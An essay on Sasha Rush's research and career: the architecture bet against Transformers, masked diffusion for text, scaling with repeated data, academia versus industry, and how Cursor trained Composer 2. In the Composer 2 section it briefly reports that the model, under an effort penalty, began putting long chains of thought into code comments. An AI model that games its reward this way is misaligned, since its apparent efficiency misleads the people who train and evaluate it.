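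The approach was more useful for reasoning models, because they write thousands of tokens before they answer. For *M1* (2025), Wang, Rush, Dao and others, including Ritter from the o1 talk, converted a 3-billion-parameter Llama into a hybrid and trained it on mathematics, ending with reinforcement learning. It performed about as well as a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, although that model had only 1.5 billion parameters. M1 generated text more than three times as fast as a Transformer of its own size. In a fixed amount of time, it could therefore make more attempts at each problem, and taking the most common answer made it more accurate than DeepSeek's model.

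The group tried the same substitution in an image generator. In *Efficient Diffusion Models without Attention*, Yan, Jiatao Gu (then at Apple) and Rush put state space layers at the core of the model.

### Filling in the blanks

A diffusion model for images learns to remove noise, then makes a picture from pure noise. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024), by Subham Sahoo, Rush, Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues at Cornell, applies this method to text, with blanks in place of noise. Training hides a random share of the tokens, and the model learns to restore them. The simplest version divides the error by the share hidden, so that text with a few blanks counts as much as text with many. To generate text, the model starts with only blanks and fills in several at each step, instead of writing one token at a time from left to right.

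The recipe did better than earlier diffusion models for text and came close to matching ordinary left-to-right models. It does not help Rush much with his bet, because the network that fills the blanks was mainly a Transformer. Potts had already asked him in 2022 whether diffusion would count, and Rush said he was not sure about a diffusion model made mostly of self-attention and would have to talk to Frankle.

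### How much repeated text is worth

Rush acknowledged to Potts that researchers, himself included, might prize new models too much. He had heard good arguments that scaling, learning rates and distributed computing are interesting scientific questions too, and that keeping the architecture fixed makes many of them more interesting.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) is that kind of research. Niklas Muennighoff and Rush wrote it with colleagues from Hugging Face, Harvard and the University of Turku. A scaling law predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. DeepMind's 2022 version recommends about 20 tokens per parameter and assumes that the model never trains on the same text twice. Many languages don't have enough text for this, and even English will run short at some point. The paper examines how much a model gains from training on the same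 text again.

Its answer replaces the number of tokens in the scaling law with an effective number, *D*′:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

*U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. The constant *R*\* came out at about 15.4. With four passes, *R* is 3 and *D*′ is 3.7*U*, or 93% of the value of 4*U* new tokens. With forty passes, *R* is 39 and *D*′ is 15.2*U*, or 38% of the value of 40*U* new tokens. The fortieth pass alone adds about 8% of what a pass over new text would. *D*′ never exceeds 16.4*U*, regardless of the number of passes.

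Extra parameters lose their value faster than extra passes do, so a team that is short of text should train a smaller model for longer. The paper tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute. A model with 6.3 billion parameters and nearly ten passes did better than one that followed DeepMind's rule, with 8.7 billion parameters and about seven passes. Because *D*′ only ever rises, the formula cannot describe a model that gets worse because it has begun to memorise its text. The constant also comes from models of up to 9 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

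Training on the same text for up to four passes works nearly as well as training on new text, which is a useful rule for anyone who trains models. Finding it required no new architecture, but it took about 400 training runs. Judging by Khandelwal and colleagues' estimate for the largest Pythia model they timed, the 8.7-billion-parameter run alone would take more than four months on four A100s. The team used LUMI, a publicly funded European supercomputer in Finland. As with BLOOM, academics could do the work once a public body had supplied the machine. Scaling research seems harder to do on a small budget than inventing an architecture, because finding a scaling law takes many runs at many sizes, including some large ones.

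### Where the bet stands

Companies have adopted state space models and their relatives, mostly in hybrids that keep some attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses a recurrent form of attention in three quarters of its layers. IBM's Granite 4.0, from the following month, has nine Mamba layers for each attention layer. Designs with no ordinary attention are used on small devices. The team behind one of them, RWKV, had put a version on 1.5 billion Windows machines by the end of 2024, according to Latent Space (2024), and had also converted a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, much as Rush's group converted Llama.

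The Chinese company MiniMax built a large hybrid model in early 2025 but returned to full attention for its next main model that October, because the hybrid had shown weaknesses in complex reasoning at larger scale. Frankle has had similar experiences with ideas that looked good until someone built them.

Diffusion has also reached the market. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor who also runs Inception Labs, presented the company's Mercury 2 in TWIML AI's *The Race to Production-Grade Diffusion LLMs with Stefano Ermon* (2026). The model writes several tokens at once, and Ermon says it is five to ten times as fast as small frontier models. Its selling point is speed, for uses such as voice, where people will not wait.

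In early December 2026 the bet still has a few weeks to run, and the forecasts favour Frankle. A question opened on the forecasting site Metaculus in May 2024 stood at 98% for Transformers in October 2025, with 19 forecasters. Manifold, where traders use play money, was at only 64% in April 2026. The gap may have more to do with the wording than with the technology. One Manifold trader asked how hybrids such as Jamba, which mixes Mamba and attention layers, would count. Another had asked Rush about mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parts, and reported his answer that they are Transformers as long as the experts are. If Rush also counts hybrids as Transformers, it is hard to see how he could win. If hybrids count against Frankle, the result could depend on the designs of the leading closed models, which their makers do not publish.

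Rush's deadline may also have been too early. Christian Szegedy, a founding scientist of xAI, told Shwartz-Ziv and Roush, the hosts of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, in May 2026 that he was sure Transformers would not be the dominant architecture in five years. People were making similar predictions in 2022. The hope behind the bet has been closer to fulfilled than the bet. Gu, who by 2024 was an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Dao did develop something new, and large companies now build on it, though they usually keep some attention.

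## Universities and companies: Rush's comparison and his own moves

In the 2022 interview, Potts asked Rush what universities and companies could learn from each other. Rush had posts at Cornell Tech and Hugging Face. He had also been a software engineer before graduate school, worked at Google for a while, and been a postdoctoral researcher at Facebook.

### What each side could borrow

Rush's first wish for universities was fewer meetings and shorter emails. He told Potts that Hugging Face protected its employees' time "in a very extreme way" and that academia didn't seem to. He also wanted to bring in code review, in which colleagues criticise a change to a program before it is accepted. He thought research groups needed more software engineering, though papers did not, and that colleagues should review drafts of papers in the same way. He already supervised his students a bit like this.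 They chose their projects and wrote him proposals and work plans, and he went through the details. One of them called him a "research compiler", because he answered problems with the equivalent of "Error line 12".

He thought graduate admissions were badly out of date. Applicants compete for a few departments even though many departments have good professors, and a year can pass between starting the application essay and starting the degree.

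On what companies could learn, Rush said that people in industry who take up research struggle to work out what a research question is. He saw research as finding a specific thing that nobody knows and giving some insight into it, and thought the amount of work didn't matter. He thought most startups probably shouldn't do research, because they have to find out what they are and earn money, and have little time left for thoughtful projects. He recommended a PhD to students who wanted to do deep research.

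People often asked Rush why he was in academia. "I often don't even understand the question," he said. He said that teaching was necessary and that industry research was remarkable but "extremely narrow". "Facebook is not Bell Labs," he added, referring to the AT&T laboratory famous for work in many fields, from transistors to information theory. In his view, a couple of companies were doing good research in deep learning, but that did not make them a replacement for universities.

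The charge of narrowness is now the most dated. According to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), Anthropic now recruits physicists, economists and philosophers, OpenAI has hired people who worked on black holes and string theory, and Google DeepMind employs biologists and fusion experts. But the article also cites a Financial Times report that Google had reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors within a year. AlphaFold is Google's Nobel-winning program for predicting protein structures. Two of them worked on an AI coding team before leaving for Anthropic. Google replied that its science teams had widened their work without changing direction. Companies now cover far more subjects than in 2022, but they can still move researchers to work on their main model, while a university can't easily reassign a tenured professor.

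### From Hugging Face to Cursor

Rush joined Hugging Face in 2019, when it had perhaps 10 to 15 people. He thought he was most useful when helping teams decide what a paper should contain and which experiments to run. Double roles like his were common before ChatGPT, when the big corporate laboratories often let established academics keep a university post at least part-time so they could continue teaching and training graduate students (Fortune, 2025).

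In 2024, his last year at Hugging Face, Rush helped start the Conference on Language Modeling. The papers there that year included Zephyr, from a company team, and a university paper on choosing training data. Conferences also help companies recruit. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia. Their data cover 2005 to 2020, before the new conference began.

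Rush then went to Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, and for a time he again held two jobs. *The Future of Coding Agents with Sasha Rush (Cursor/Cornell)* (2026), an episode of The Information Bottleneck, still introduced him in April as both a Cursor researcher and a Cornell professor. His professorship ended that year, and his last day at Cursor was 24 August. He does not seem to have said publicly why he left either job or what he would do next.

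### How Cursor trained Composer 2

At Cursor, Rush worked on Composer 2, a model for programming tasks. A user describes a problem, and the model reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web until it has a solution. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 54 contributors without specifying what each of them did. They include Rush and Niklas Muennighoff, who had earlier studied training on repeated text together.

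Cursor built the model from an existing open-weight model instead of pretraining one from scratch. It compared three Chinese models and chose Kimi K2.5, a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters that uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Kimi scored highest on Cursor's test of programming knowledge, with 83% against 69% for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek was better at keeping track of edits to a file and at predicting Cursor's own code, but Kimi also ran efficiently on Cursor's machines.

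The team first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large amount of code. To check that this was worthwhile, it trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on three amounts of code, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model makes several attempts at each task in a close copy of the Cursor editor. Each attempt gets a reward *r* for code that is correct, concise and well made, and training compares it with the group's average:

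$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5. Training then makes the first two more likely, with a weight of +0.5 each, and the last two less likely, with a weight of −0.5 each. A common version of the method also divides by the group's standard deviation, which would turn these weights into +1 and −1. Cursor left that step out. Suppose all four attempts are correct but one is slightly clumsy, and the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. The clumsy attempt is only 0.015 below the average, but dividing by the standard deviation would give it a weight of −1.73, a stronger penalty than the −1 for each failed attempt in the first example.

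The reward also includes a penalty for effort, *x*, which combines the length of the model's text with the number of steps it takes:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

The constants *k* and *q* set the penalty curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 2, going from 1 to 2 units of effort raises the penalty by 0.17, but going from 9 to 10 raises it by only 0.009. The model therefore learns to handle easy requests quickly and can still work for a long time on hard ones. The team had to keep watching for side effects. At one point the model began leaving long chains of thought in code comments, and it sometimes stopped using any tool but the terminal.

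Cursor also examined a disputed claim by some researchers that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, the model's average score should rise, but its best result out of many attempts should hardly change. Both rose for Composer 2. This is a research question by Rush's own definition, and a company answered it, at least for one model. The scores below are percentages from Cursor's own setup, and the figures in brackets are those the other models' makers reported.

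| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

These were strong results in March 2026 for a model that was much cheaper to run than its rivals. The largest gain over Kimi is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. Its tasks are harder and vaguer than those in public benchmarks. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for two versions of SWE-bench. The tasks are private, so they are unlikely to have leaked into training data, but outsiders can't check the scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores less than one point above the figure Kimi's makers reported.

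### What a university could run

Cursor described its method in detail, down to the number formats, and released some of its low-level GPU code. It named the chip, Nvidia's B300, and said the GPUs were in three regions. It did not give the number of GPUs, the training time, the cost or the number of tokens. It described the text for continued pretraining only as a "large code-dominated data mix", although Rush had said in 2024 that the data was the real secret.

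Memory alone puts such a model out of reach of most laboratories. Even at one byte per parameter, Kimi's weights take up 1,040 gigabytes, and four A100s hold at most 320. Training all the weights commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which would fill the memory of more than 200 A100s.

A rich university might manage part of it. In a 2025 guest lecture, Xia put the pretraining of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 1.5 million GPU-hours, or about four months on Princeton's cluster. Composer 2 uses four times as many parameters for each token. By a rough calculation, every trillion tokens of continued pretraining would occupy the whole cluster for about a month, and reinforcement learning would take more time. The Qwen experiment is closer to university scale, since a 30-billion-parameter model just about fits on one machine with eight A100s. But a university would still lack Cursor's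 editor, its users and its platform for running hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once.

Some universities are buying more hardware. Columbia Engineering has described a GPU cluster that will cost about $10 million, and in October 2026 Harvard was considering a $25 million investment (LaChance, 2026, *Harvard Considers Investing $25 Million to Increase AI Computing Capacity*). Cursor's plans were growing faster. In June 2026 it announced that it was training a model from scratch with SpaceX, which had bought Cursor's parent company. The model would take 10 to 20 times the compute of earlier Cursor models, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. The earlier Composer models started from open weights, but outsiders can't build on the new base model unless Cursor releases it.

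### What Chen and Rakhlin would have universities do

Danqi Chen, a computer scientist at Princeton, addressed the same problem in a talk at Columbia in December 2024. *Training Language Models* (Lobjanidze, 2024) reported that she put evaluation first, saying that academics can build tests that show what large models can and cannot do, including closed ones. But she also wanted academics to train models, because she believed that only people who train them can find better ways to do it. She suggested models of two or three billion parameters for studying pretraining data, where most methods for choosing good text still relied on simple rules or on resemblance to sources like Wikipedia. She said post-training was usually much more affordable.

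Chen and Rush agree on most of this, though Rush put more hope in new architectures. He also had doubts about research that only puts questions to finished models. In 2022 he came away from a conference's posters on prompting "relatively depressed", and told Potts that researchers had almost become clients of the model, trying to work out how to talk to "this pile of parameters". He did see practical value in prompting, since a journalist with a heap of Supreme Court records might soon get for $10 what used to require labelled data and a specially trained model. Chen's tests have a clearer scientific purpose than much of that prompting work, but they depend just as much on a company's model.

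By October 2026, Sasha Rakhlin, who directs MIT's Statistics and Data Science Center, had told Koperniak (2026), in *3 Questions*, that universities should prepare for AI that is smarter than people in many, perhaps most, kinds of intellectual work. He thought progress was fastest where a computer could check the answer quickly, as with formal proofs and programs. Rush had said that academics' special strength was finding the question, but Rakhlin warned against assuming that AI will remain unable to formulate problems, or defining valuable work as whatever AI can't yet do.

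Rakhlin's practical advice is nevertheless close to what Rush had been doing. A polished paper is weaker evidence of its author's skill than it used to be, so departments might give more credit for replication, shared datasets, informative failures and good questions. Cornell Tech's tenure process, which counted outside work such as open-source tools, was an early move in that direction. Rakhlin also worried that students who hand routine coding and calculation to AI will miss the small failures that build judgment. Rush's tensor puzzles provide that kind of practice, but only if students solve them without help from a model.

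### The professors who left

Rush was one of many professors at AI companies in 2026. 爱范儿 cites a rough count by The Atlantic of more than 80 current or former professors at four firms. In July, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the top prize in mathematics and told reporters minutes later that he was joining OpenAI (Tiku, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, 2026). Google and Anthropic had hired three prominent economists since May, and some observers worried that corporate backing would distort their research. In September, the dean of Stanford's business school said she worried about losing faculty (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026).

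Compute is a large part of industry's appeal. When Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined Google DeepMind, she wanted the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires. Pay also matters. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 42,000 researchers, found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001.

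Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, argued that losing professors to closed laboratories weakens the West's open models against China's, according to 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Her colleague Joey Gonzalez described an ideal cycle in which professors go into industry, learn from it and bring the knowledge back to their students. But he expected most of those on leave to stay in industry, because it would be very hard to give up a company's resources for a few graduate students with little equipment.

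Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, explain why they stayed at their universities. They worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. They say company researchers now have not only more GPUs but also models that are months ahead of anything the public can use.

Some professors do return. Chen spent the 2025–26 academic year at the startup Thinking Machines Lab and describes that year in the past tense on her Princeton page. But about 70% of the researchers who moved to companies were still at one five years later, according to 爱范儿's account of the Akcigit study, so Gonzalez is probably right about most of his colleagues.

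Rush's own career is awkward for his argument. In 2022 he struggled to see why anyone would ask why he stayed in academia, and within four years he had left. His homepage from his time at Cursor lists his subject as post-training for coding and long tasks, which he worked on with a model that no ordinary university laboratory could train. A critic could reasonably conclude that even a believer in small-budget research found that the questions he cared about had moved to companies.

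But one career is weak evidence about where research is best done, especially without stated reasons. Rush also left Cursor, only months after the Composer 2 report, and that does not prove that companies are a bad place for research. He had never told academics to stay away from companies. His work is open, so wherever he is employed, anyone can still check the formula for repeated text or convert a Llama model with his group's method.

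Data on whole groups of researchers are more worrying for universities than Rush's own career, but they also support part of what he said about academia's value. According to a University of Chicago summary of *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, researchers who move permanently to industry write 65% fewer papers a year on average and file 530% more patents. Some of them might have published less anyway, but a drop that large suggests companies do not replace the public research that universities lose.
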